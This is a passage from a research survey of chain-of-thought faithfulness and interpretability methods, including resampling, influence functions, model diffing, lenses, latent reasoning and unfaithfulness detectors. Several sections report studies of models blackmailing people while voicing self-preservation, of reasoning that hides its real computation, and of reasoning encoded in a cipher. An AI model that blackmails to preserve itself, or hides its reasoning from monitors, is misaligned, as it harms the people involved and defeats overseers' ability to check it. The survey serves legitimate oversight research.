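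A small effect from an edited sentence is therefore weak evidence that the model's own sentences have little effect. For example, some models rarely followed errors inserted in mistake tests, but a model may treat an inserted error as something to correct. However, a resampled expression of doubt may be more specific to the situation than a handwritten one, so some of the difference between their effects could come from what the sentences say rather than who wrote them.

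Repetition also complicates resampling, because after the experimenter replaces a sentence, the model may express the same idea a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample again whenever the idea returns, and call the number of interventions needed to remove it the sentence's resilience. They then compare the outcomes of traces in which the idea never reappears with those of traces that contain it.

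Self-preservation statements, such as one that put the model's survival before other ethical considerations, disappeared after about one to four interventions, and their absence hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. Some of this difference may be a selection effect, because a trace that never returns to a blackmail plan is unlikely to end in blackmail.

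Macar and colleagues think the result challenges the view that self-preservation drives the behaviour. It shows that the written declarations contribute little, but a tendency towards self-preservation could still affect the behaviour without appearing in the text, by making the model more likely to look for leverage or write a plan. Removing the declarations would leave that tendency in place.

### Influences that build up across a trace

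Resampling can also locate an influence that the trace never mentions. Zaman and Srivastava had shown that a hint can affect the answer through the chain of thought, and Macar and colleagues asked where in the chain this happens. They gave a distilled DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a remark that a professor favoured a wrong option, and collected 40 traces that ended on that option without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from each question, added the first sentence of the trace, and had the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

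The share of continuations that chose the hinted option usually rose gradually as the borrowed text grew longer. The hint had apparently affected many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". In the full set of traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. A search for one decisive sentence would miss this kind of gradual influence. A threshold like the one Du and colleagues use would also miss it if every step shifted the probability by less than 0.1.

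Macar and colleagues also studied a real counterpart to the loan system. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants for an IT job, using the same résumé under names typical of Black or white men or women. They generated 500 traces for each résumé and name, grouped similar sentences, and measured how the chance of an interview changed after each kind of sentence. Remarks that the applicant was overqualified lowered that chance, and remarks about qualities unrelated to the job, such as speaking two languages, often did too. The traces almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender, but the name affected how often the model made particular kinds of remark, and these differences helped explain the bias in its decisions.

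An auditor could use the same method on Ms Yusuf's application and might find that the surname makes the model more likely to remark on time in the job, and that this remark makes the job rule more likely. That account would be more detailed than the difference in refusal rates, but the auditor would still need to explain why the surname makes the remark more likely.

### Following the links into the network

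Bogdan and colleagues looked for traces of these dependencies in the model's attention. Each layer computes attention in many separate units, called heads. The researchers found that some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, usually the same ones. Sentences used for planning, managing uncertainty or checking received the most attention from these heads, and disabling the heads reduced accuracy more than disabling other heads chosen at random.

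However, attention is only a rough guide to influence. The attention a sentence received from receiver heads had a correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling. Attention also depends on the sentence's position in the trace.

For a more direct test, the researchers blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. In the base-16 trace, sentence 12 proposes rechecking the answer 20. Blocking attention to it markedly changed the predictions in sentence 43, which notes that the two answers disagree, and in sentence 66, which explains why 20 was wrong. These results correlated only weakly with those from resampling (0.20 on average, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart). Some disagreement is expected, because blocking measures direct effects, while resampling also includes effects that pass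 through other sentences. Blocking attention also puts the network in a state that never normally occurs.

Blocking shows that sentence 43 depends on sentence 12, but not what information the network takes from sentence 12 or how its layers turn that information into the words of sentence 43. In sentence 13, the model proposed converting the number to decimal. Resampling can show how often the model makes this proposal and how much the answer depends on it, but not why the first 12 sentences made the proposal likely. That depends on the network's computation and the training that produced it.

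## What training contributed to the process

A model trained differently might have continued the first 12 sentences of the base-16 trace in another way, so a full explanation has to include where this model learned to try converting the number to decimal.

Pretraining produces a base model by training a network to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers then turn the base model into a reasoning model through reinforcement learning, distillation (training it to imitate traces that another model wrote), or both. A behavior such as backtracking could come from any of these stages.

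### Estimating what one document changed

The direct way to find out what a document contributed is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining:

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, and L(x, θ) is the loss on document x, which measures how badly the model predicts it. We want to explain the quantity f, such as the log-probability of a particular trace. ∇ means the rate of change with respect to each parameter. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the total training loss curves as the parameters change. A positive score means giving the document more weight in training would have made the trace more probable.

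Suppose a model has only one parameter, which training sets to the average of 100 numbers, and the average is 5. If the loss is (θ − x)²/2, then H is 1, and the gradient for the number 9 is 5 − 9 = −4. If f is the parameter itself, the influence of the 9 is 4. Removing the 9 lowers its weight by 1/100, so the formula predicts that the average will fall by 0.04, and it actually falls by 0.0404. The estimate is much rougher for a language model with billions of parameters.

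### Procedures and answers in the pretraining data

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used influence functions on two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered linear equations, the slope of a line through two points, and two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7. For every question, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by influence on the model's full response, including its steps.

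For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger model's. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Answers to individual steps of 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions did appear in the data, but in documents that ranked lower.

The influential documents for slope questions often showed the method instead, for example in a JavaScript function that divides y2 − y1 by x2 − x1. Such documents appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence others with different numbers. The format of the written steps explained some of this correlation, which was mostly absent for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning. Ruis and colleagues conclude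 that the models had learned procedures from many documents and were not retrieving stored solutions.

Ruis and colleagues scored only 5 million documents, a small sample of the pretraining data. They acknowledge that the models might instead depend on rare documents that the sample missed, though they consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also left out the parameters that control attention, treated the layers as independent when estimating H, and ignored the fine-tuning that had taught the models to follow instructions. Because each score covers a whole response, the ranking doesn't show which document contributed to which step.

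### Testing the estimates by retraining

Later researchers applied the technique to the reasoning stage. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, a 2025 paper on fine-tuning data, reports that hard examples from both math and coding most influenced mathematical reasoning, while easy coding tasks most influenced reasoning about code. Like Ruis and colleagues' results, this finding depends on whether the influence scores measure what they should.

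Ruis and colleagues had checked this on a smaller scale. When they removed the most influential examples from a fine-tuning set and retrained the 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, designed a stricter test for pretraining. They picked a property, such as a grammatical construction or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and trained one model on all the data and another on the data without the sentences containing it. If only the first model learned the property, they knew that the removed sentences had taught it and could check whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly.

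The highly ranked sentences were relevant on average, but some did not contain the property itself. A sentence can score highly because it shares some other feature with the query. Ruis and colleagues' control questions reduce this worry for slopes but don't remove it. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models, on at most 5.6 billion tokens, so their results don't show how well the method works on large ones.

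The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. Sindlinger and colleagues add that even a perfect estimate for one document might not be what we want, because retraining gives somewhat different results each time and because documents can matter as a group. If a thousand web pages explain the slope formula in nearly the same words, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, although the model might never have learned the formula without all of them. Retraining without the whole group would reveal this, but retraining takes a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which studied grammar with influence functions, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its results by retraining.

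### A direction that was there before reasoning training

Researchers can compare a model's hidden states before and after reasoning training. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the direction that makes a reasoning model backtrack already exists in its base model. They used Llama-3.1-8B and the distilled model that DeepSeek made from it.

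They gave both models the same traces, written by the distilled model, and computed a difference-of-means vector for backtracking from each model's hidden states at layer 10. They used the tokens 8 to 13 places before the backtracking passage, usually the start of the preceding sentence, rather than the passage itself. This makes the vector less likely to simply represent the word "wait".

When Ward and colleagues added the base model's vector to the distilled model's hidden states, the distilled model backtracked much more, about as much as with its own vector. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). Neither vector made the base model backtrack. They infer that reasoning training left the direction largely in place and taught the model to respond to it. The base model's vector does not directly raise the scores of "wait" or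 "but", so the later layers of the distilled model presumably convert it into those words.

Nobody knows what the direction represents. It was active throughout ordinary traces, and the model sometimes backtracked without it, so Ward and colleagues consider it only one part of the mechanism. They measured backtracking mainly by counting "wait" and "hmm", and adding random noise also made "wait" more common, though by less. The base model was also processing text it had not written, so the experiment shows that the base model represents something about such text, but not that it would reach the same state while solving a problem itself.

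### Why the model wrote "Wait" after a correct answer

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, isolated what training had changed. They took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and the distilled DeepSeek model based on it, and at each layer they trained a small transcoder T to supply the difference between the two models' MLPs:

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_distilled(x)

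Every feature in T therefore corresponds to something that training changed. A model that combined the distilled model's attention with the base model's MLPs, without T, wrote short answers and almost never hesitated. With T added, it wrote traces as long as the distilled model's and usually recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy the distilled model had gained.

A language model sorted 7,000 of the features by the text that activated them. Only 8.6% seemed specific to reasoning, while 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science and code. Hu and colleagues suggest that much of the training's effect came from added subject knowledge, though they call the count a rough measure.

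They then built an attribution graph for a single "Wait". The model had correctly found the two number bases in a competition problem, 21 and 49, and their sum, 70. Its most likely next token was "Wait". In the graph, the main contributors were features that promote words such as "wait", and these received input from features active on the prompt's formatting tokens. The graph had no meaningful link from the 70 to "Wait" and no features for checking an answer or expressing uncertainty.

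Removing both groups of features, 5,623 in all, lowered the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens. It also shortened responses by more than half without lowering accuracy on three of the four test sets. On the fourth, a set of competition problems, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%. Adding both groups to the version without T raised the frequency from nearly zero to 8.2, while adding either group alone raised it to at most 1.5.

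These results suggest that habit triggered the backtracking, because the graph shows no sign that the model had detected a mistake. Hu and colleagues found similar graphs in other places where the model wrote "Wait". But their graphs don't label the base model's computation or cover changes in attention, so a check for mistakes that relied on either could be hard to see. A habitual "Wait" can still be useful if the model then finds a real error as it continues writing.

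### Learning when to use a skill

If base models already contain much of what reasoning requires, training may mainly teach them when to use it. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by trying to turn base models into reasoning models through steering alone.

They first used a very small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in a reasoning model's traces into between 5 and 15 kinds. For each kind, they trained a steering vector in the base model. They then ran the two models side by side, with the base model writing the text. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, the researchers used the reasoning model's hidden state to identify a kind of step and added the matching vector to the base model's hidden state. They measured the result as

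share recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning accuracy − base accuracy)

The table gives percent accuracy on MATH-500 for five of the nine pairs. The ORZ models learned by reinforcement learning alone, without imitating another model's traces.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 82.7% |
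| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 59.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14.3% |

Across three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for distilled models, but their detailed results match that figure only if we include QwQ-32B in the average. The four distilled models alone average about 8%.

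The three pairs with 32 billion parameters make the fairest comparison, because they start from the same base model and have similar gaps to close. Steering added 20.7 points for the model trained by reinforcement learning and about 5 points for each of the others. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation also changes the skills. They acknowledge that their vectors may instead be worse at capturing what distillation does.

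In the hybrids for models trained by reinforcement learning, the researchers steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. They argue that so few interventions and vectors could not pass the answers to the base model. In two of these hybrids, choosing the kind of step at random reduced the share recovered from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, so the choice of vector matters. However, the reasoning model processed the whole text and determined every intervention. The experiment shows that a base model can carry out the steps when a reasoning model chooses the moments, but not how the reasoning model chooses them.

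Ward and colleagues studied the same Llama pair that appears in the table. They found a direction for backtracking in the base model, but it had no effect there. This is consistent with the other paper, in which steering the base model recovered almost none of the gap. Distillation seems to have added a mechanism that responds to a direction the base model already had, and steering the base model cannot supply that mechanism.

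### Comparing features after two kinds of training

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, made a more controlled comparison. They trained two versions of the same base model on the same mathematics dataset, one by imitating a teacher's traces and the other by reinforcement learning. To compare the three models, they used crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that describe the hidden states of several models with one shared set of features. Each feature has a separate output vector for each model, and the sizes of these vectors show which model the feature mainly belongs to:

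specificity = ‖w_trained‖ / (‖w_base‖ + ‖w_trained‖)

A feature that both models share equally scores 0.5, and one that exists only in the trained model scores 1. Most features scored around 0.5 after either kind of training, but imitation produced many features above 0.8, while reinforcement learning produced few. This agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' conclusion, which they reached by a quite different method.

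Shi and colleagues also looked for features that could explain why reinforcement learning improved performance on general multiple-choice questions. They collected questions that the trained model got right and the base model got wrong, and found 50 features in one Qwen model and 16 in another that were more active in the trained model on all five question sets. When they switched these features off, the trained models got 14% to 46% of these questions wrong. When they amplified the features in the base models, the base models got 12.5% to 55.6% of the questions right.

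These percentages overstate the effect, because the researchers measured them only on questions that the trained model had answered correctly and the base model had answered incorrectly. Any disturbance could only lower the trained model's score on these questions and raise the base model's. On a question with four options, a model that drops a wrong answer and picks another at random will be right a third of the time, and several of the gains were about that size. Amplifying random features to the same strength would show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen ones. Shi and colleagues also read the features at the last token of the input, so even a real effect would not explain how the model writes a particular step. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) makes a narrower claim about reinforcement learning, but it concerns tool use, not reasoning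 traces.

The difference between distillation and reinforcement learning limits what we can conclude from earlier experiments. Much of the work on backtracking, including the papers by Ward, Hu and their colleagues, uses distilled models because they are small and anyone can download them. If distillation changes a model in ways that reinforcement learning doesn't, a mechanism found in a distilled model may not exist in one trained by reinforcement learning. Models trained only by reinforcement learning may not be representative either, since QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, resembled the distilled models.

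### When a model stops using its own step

None of these comparisons shows why some models come to depend on their written steps and others don't. The researchers behind *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* studied this in transformers with only three layers, which they trained from scratch on one kind of arithmetic problem:

a × b − c → d − c → o

The first part is the prompt, the second is a written reasoning step, and the third, o, is the solution. All calculations are modulo 97, so results wrap around after 96. A correct example is 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

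The researchers defined faithfulness in two ways. Under the first, a model is faithful if both its step and its solution are correct, but a model could meet this standard by computing the solution from the prompt without using its own step. The second therefore requires the solution to follow from the step even when an experimenter has changed the step. If the experimenter replaces 18 − 19 with 30 − 19, a model that uses the step answers 11, which the researchers call stepwise reasoning. A model that answers 96 has not used the step, which they call skip-step reasoning.

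They then added errors to the training data. In some examples, they replaced a number in the prompt with a random one, and in others they replaced d in the reasoning step, but they never changed the solution. A model can therefore predict the solution better from the prompt when the step contains an error, and better from the step when the prompt contains one.

When the data contained no errors, the models learned to use the step, even though computing everything from the prompt would have fitted the data just as well. They still used it when errors in the steps were rare. Once the error rate in the steps passed a threshold, which depended on the error rate in the prompts, the models quickly became unfaithful by both definitions. The researchers attribute the delay to a preference for simple rules, because computing the answer from the step takes one operation (d − c) and computing it from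 the prompt takes two (a × b − c). When they made the prompt harder to evaluate but left the step unchanged, the models kept using the step at higher error rates.

The models' behavior also depended on how long they were trained. When 1% of prompts and 10% of steps contained errors, the models first learned the format, then used the step, then gave almost uniform probabilities to all solutions whenever the prompt and the step disagreed, and finally ignored the step. When 10% of both contained errors, they stayed in the third, uncertain stage. When 10% of prompts but only 1% of steps contained errors, they kept using the step. The researchers describe the uncertain stage as implicit self-verification, since the network has to compare the prompt with the step to detect a disagreement, but this is very different from writing "let me check that".

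Another experiment tested problems with shortcuts, such as those where the last operation multiplies by 0. The paper reports that shortcuts encourage models to skip the step, but one of its main measures cannot show this. The measure counts how often the solution stays the same after the experimenter changes the step. If the last operation is d × 0, the solution is 0 for every d, so even a model that follows the step perfectly would seem to ignore it.

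The thresholds are unlikely to apply to large models, and the study covers only training by next-token prediction, without reinforcement learning. But the condition that produced unfaithful models, training on wrong steps followed by right answers, may still be common. If developers keep a written trace whenever its final answer is right, their training set will contain such traces. Puduppully and colleagues often saw them in their hardest word problems. A model trained to imitate many of these traces may learn to compute its answer from the question rather than from its written steps, and those steps could look the same as before.

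## Translating hidden computation into words

When a model computes its answer without using its written steps, a reader has to look for the computation in the hidden states. A probe tests only for a property its designer chose in advance, and an attribution graph is readable only after someone has labelled its features. Other methods turn hidden states directly into words, which would help most where the trace is unreadable or incomplete.

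Models can do some useful work without a readable trace. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models filler text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, and then made them answer arithmetic problems immediately. The filler was the same for every problem, so it contained nothing about any particular one. Several recent models still answered more accurately with the filler, but others gained nothing, and the effect depended on the task and the kind of filler. Lanham and colleagues had earlier found no benefit from dots in an older model.

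The gains from filler were small compared with those from a written chain of thought. In one experiment, a Qwen model benefited from filler even when the filler tokens couldn't attend to the question, so extra computation on the question can't fully explain the gains.

### The logit lens

The simplest translation method is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020. A network normally applies its output layer, which gives every token a score (a logit), only to the top hidden state. The lens applies the same output layer to the hidden state at an earlier layer l:

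p = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

W_U has one row for each token in the vocabulary, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Suppose hidden states contained only two numbers and the vocabulary only two words, "cat" with the row (2, 0) and "dog" with the row (0, 2). If we ignore the rescaling, a hidden state of (1, 2) gives "cat" a score of 2 and "dog" a score of 4, so the lens gives "dog" a probability of 88%.

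The logit lens can work below the top layer because each layer adds its changes to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so a word may be visible several layers before the model writes it. The lens needs no training, and researchers don't have to guess beforehand which words to look for. However, it returns only single tokens, and it relies on the earlier layer storing information in the same format as the last one.

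### Recovering reasoning written in a cipher

*Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (Fang and Marks, 2025) tested the lens on a model whose trace people could not read directly. The model reasoned in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Albany" becomes "Nyonal".

The open-weight models they tried did not reason coherently in ROT-13 when asked, so they trained one to do it. They collected responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, converted the reasoning into ROT-13, left the answers in English, and fine-tuned the model on about 85,500 of these examples. They then asked it 50 questions about the capital of the state where a famous person was born or died. One question described the person only as the first American woman in space, so the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California to answer. It answered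 72% of the questions correctly. Its encoded traces named the right person 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7%, allowing for typos.

For each encoded word, the researchers measured the probability the lens assigned to its English translation. The probability was low at layer 40 of 80 and highest around layer 58. Activation probes also detected the relevant people and states, mostly in somewhat earlier layers.

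To recover whole traces, they built a pipeline with three steps:

1. Take the lens's most probable token at each position and drop repeated words.
2. Have a Llama model with 8 billion parameters turn the resulting fragments into a readable paragraph.
3. Have a larger Llama model rate, from 0 to 10, how closely the paragraph matches the real trace, decoded from ROT-13.

Paragraphs based on layer 58 scored much higher than those based on layer 40. Averaging over neighbouring layers hardly helped, but keeping only the tokens that the lens gave with high confidence clearly did. For a question about the birthplace of the president in 1905, the layer-58 fragments included Roosevelt, New York City and Albany in a sensible order. The layer-40 fragments also included "Roosevelt" but were mostly meaningless.

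The pipeline never used the cipher's rule, so the result is encouraging for anyone worried that models might develop private codes. But the cipher was an easy case. Fang and Marks point out that they trained the model on translations of its own English reasoning and changed the model only slightly, so its middle layers may have kept working in English. A code that emerged during reinforcement learning might not correspond to English word by word.

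The grader also measured success against the trace itself, by comparing the word the lens recovered with the word the model was writing. A perfect score would give us the trace in plain English, and we would still have the same questions about it as about any other trace, such as how the model got from the question to Roosevelt.

### A lens for words the model may say later

A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, explain how it works. For each layer l, a matrix J_l records how a small change to the hidden state there alters the top-layer hidden states, at the same token and at all later ones:

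J_l = average over t of Σ ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(l,t), summed over t′ ≥ t

p = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

Here L is the top layer, and t and t′ are positions in the text. The average runs over many passages of ordinary text. The logit lens is the special case in which J_l leaves the hidden state unchanged. In the two-word example, suppose the later layers swap the two numbers. The logit lens decodes (1, 2) as "dog", while the Jacobian lens first converts it to (2, 1) and decodes that as "cat", the word the network would go on to output.

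Each row of the matrix W_U J_l corresponds to one token and gives a direction in the hidden states of layer l. A state that points in this direction makes the model more disposed to say that token, now or later. Together these directions form what Gurnee and colleagues call J-space.

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, the psychological theory that a limited set of contents is available to many mental processes at once. Applied to a language model, the claim is that the contents it can put into words play this role. The paper calls the middle layers "workspace" layers and the later ones "motor" layers. A reading from the lens alone can't establish this claim. An experimenter has to change one representation and find that several different uses of it change together. For instance, replacing the representation of Texas with that of California should change what the model says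 about the capital, the governor and the largest city.

The lens's definition also means that it will miss some things. It has no separate direction for a thought that no single token expresses. And because J_l is an average, opposite effects can cancel out. If part of the hidden state makes "yes" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely in the other half, the lens will show no connection between that part and "yes", even if that part determines the answer every time.

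### VERITAS

Wang, He and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to build VERITAS, a detector of unfaithful traces. They started with questions that each had a faithful and an unfaithful trace. They ran each trace through a model, divided it into five equal phases, and averaged the hidden states at the ends of sentences and clauses. For every layer and phase, they subtracted the unfaithful average from the faithful one. They then searched a list of 2,048 words for those whose lens directions were closest to this difference, and called these words anchors.

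For a new trace, VERITAS measures how closely the hidden states point towards the anchors. It records where in the network and the trace this happens, which anchors are involved, and how steadily the pattern changes from one layer or phase to the next. A simple classifier then predicts whether the trace is faithful.

The researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on faithful and on unfaithful traces. Guessing would score 0.5. Across five sets of traces, VERITAS averaged 0.749 with the hidden states of Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with those of Llama 3.1 8B, while the best competing methods averaged 0.655 and 0.644. The 16.0% improvement over activation probes given in the paper's summary is relative and amounts to about 10 percentage points. VERITAS did best on BonaFide, a collection of hint tests (0.852 and 0.884), and worst on biomedical questions (0.641 and 0.621).

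The anchors suggest what the classifier responds to. The researchers sorted them by hand into four groups and found that faithful traces leaned towards words about the given information, such as "context", and later towards words about checking. Unfaithful traces leaned towards words about explaining and reporting. This pattern is easier to understand than a probe's list of weights, but it is only a general tendency and doesn't show what the model computed in any one trace.

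A more basic problem with calling the result an account of the model's computation is that the model that read a trace was often not the one that wrote it. Ten models wrote the BonaFide traces, and four, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the others. Wang and colleagues ran all of them through Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.1 8B. When a model reads back a trace it wrote, after the same prompt, it recomputes the hidden states it had while writing. When Qwen reads a trace by Gemini, the hidden states show how Qwen processes the text, and they reflect Gemini's computation only through the words it wrote.

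For most of these traces, then, VERITAS can only be detecting signs of unfaithfulness in the text. Those signs could be enough on BonaFide, because its labels depend on whether the trace mentions that the model used the hint. The language models that judged the same traces by reading them did much worse, but they had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a stronger model might close much of the gap.

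The detector also transfers less well than the paper's percentages suggest. A classifier trained on one set of questions from FaithCoT-Bench kept 88% to 90% of its balanced accuracy on another. But a detector whose balanced accuracy falls from 0.72 to 0.64 has kept 89% of it while losing more than a third of its advantage over guessing. The researchers recommend treating the detector's output as a diagnostic aid, not as the true explanation.

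### Models that reason in vectors

In latent reasoning, a model does its intermediate work in vectors and writes no steps. Coconut, an early design, takes the top-layer hidden state at one position and feeds it back in as the next input instead of a token. Developers like this because it takes fewer passes through the network, but it leaves only hidden states for anyone who wants to read the reasoning.

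*KaVa* (Kuzina, Whatmough and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model to imitate the internal record of its own written reasoning. As a transformer processes a trace, each attention head stores a key and a value for every token. The key is a vector that determines how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value is a vector containing the information they copy from it. KaVa keeps only as many of these pairs as there are latent steps, favoring pairs that matter to the answer and don't duplicate others, then trains the latent steps to reproduce them. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters trained this way solved 56.5% of GSM8K problems, compared with 61.6% with a written chain and 30.9% with no chain.

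The researchers applied the logit lens to the latent steps. In one problem, Mrs Taylor buys two televisions at $650 each with a 25% discount. The most probable tokens for the first six steps were "650", "*", "2", "=", "130" and "0", which spell out the first line of a normal solution. The size of the discount, 325, was the second most probable token at a later step. The model then correctly answered $975.

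That model had learned from traces containing only equations. A second version learned from traces in ordinary English, and its latent steps for the same problem read as "total", "of" and a long row of dollar signs. It also answered $975, and its overall accuracy was almost the same, at 55.7%. Kuzina and colleagues suggest that short traces usually fit into the latent steps whole, so each step corresponds to one token. With long traces, they suggest, a single latent step has to match keys and values from several tokens, so it no longer corresponds to any one of them. If they are right, readability depends on the length of the training traces and is weak evidence of how well the model reasons.

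Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, examined many more cases, using Coconut and a related design called CODI. They took the ten most probable tokens at each latent step and had a program search them for a complete reference solution, working backwards from the answer. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the program found 30, then 40, then 70. It found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of the word problems that the models answered correctly, and less often for the ones they got wrong.

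Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found that latent steps can have little effect on the answer. On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answer when the researchers removed the latent reasoning entirely. Earlier papers had attributed the models' success on these problems to a parallel search in the latent steps. But when Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer with or without latent steps, the two modes scored within 0.4 percentage points of each other on the logic problems, so the advantage apparently came from the training.

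*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) likewise reports that disturbing Coconut's latent steps has little effect, and describes the steps as placeholders. Researchers should check that the model uses a latent step before they translate it.

### Text that the reasoning never reads

PLaT, which Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning*, has a separate component for putting its vectors into words. A planner produces a series of vectors, each computed from the question and the vectors before it. A decoder turns each vector into a short piece of text, up to eight tokens long in the main version:

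s_k = Planner(question, s_1, …, s_(k−1))

text_k ~ Decoder(s_k)

The last pieces of text contain the answer. The planner never receives any text, and the decoder receives only the current vector and the text it has already generated for that vector. The only effect of the earlier text is that the system stops after detecting "The answer is:" and the answer that follows.

PLaT is therefore the reverse of the code-writing system built by Lyu and colleagues, in which the answer came entirely from the chain. Changing "30" to "40" in an intermediate step of a PLaT trace would never change the answer, because no later computation uses that written step. Every PLaT trace is completely unfaithful by the standard of a mistake test, or of the necessity condition that Jia and colleagues propose.

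This verdict seems too harsh, because a trace can accurately describe a computation without affecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition requires only accuracy, and a PLaT trace could be accurate. To find out, researchers would have to edit the vectors instead of the text. If the decoder writes "30" for some vector, they could alter the vector until the decoder writes "40", run the planner from there, and see whether the later text and the answer change to match.

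Even so, it isn't obvious which text to test, because the planner's vectors are fixed for a given question but the decoder samples its words, so it can describe the same vector in several ways. With ten samples for each question, a vector produced 4.65 different texts on average, of which a language model classified 4.35 as compatible with a reference solution. In one case, however, the decoder's most probable answer was −10, while another sample from the same vector gave the correct answer, 10. At least one of these descriptions is wrong if the vector contains a single result. The vector might instead leave the sign open, in which case both descriptions are misleading and only the whole range of samples represents it properly.

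Training doesn't ensure that the decoder's text describes the planner's computation either. It rewards the planner and decoder for reproducing the steps of a reference solution, so the decoder learns to write text that resembles a good solution. This probably forces the vectors to carry information about those steps, but it doesn't force the planner to use that information to reach the answer. Wang, Peng and colleagues warn that the text may be fluent and still "fail to faithfully describe the computation".

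PLaT is also less accurate than a written chain. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, its first attempt was right on 36.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 50.0% for a written chain. With 128 attempts per problem, PLaT got at least one right on 80.6% of problems, compared with 93.2% for a written chain.

### When another model writes the description

A lens is a fixed calculation, but it produces fragments that somebody has to interpret. Fang and Marks used a language model to interpret them. Other researchers go further and feed one model's hidden states to a second model, a verbaliser, which answers questions about them in ordinary sentences. These answers are also generated text, and they may be plausible without being accurate. A third model's explanation of how the verbaliser produced them would have the same problem.

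We can avoid this regress if the description makes a claim we can check without relying on another description. We don't need to know how the verbaliser reached the claim, just as we can test a witness's statement without knowing how her memory works.

A simple way to test whether a verbaliser uses the hidden states is to take them away. A correct description is evidence that it does only if the verbaliser gets it wrong without them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) applied this test to tasks that earlier work had used to evaluate verbalisers. On some of them, the descriptions contained only information that the verbaliser could have inferred from the first model's input text. Suppose a verbaliser is given the loan model's hidden states and generates the description that the model is about to use the job rule because Ms Yusuf has only two years in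 her job. Anyone who had read her application and the bank's rules could have guessed that.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe check a translation by changing the question. They generate candidate steps for a latent vector, predict how the change should affect the lens's reading if each candidate is right, and run the altered question. For example, if Carmen had solved four crosswords, the 30 should become 40. They could verify a whole solution for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. The method needs no reference solution, so it could in principle be used on problems nobody has solved.

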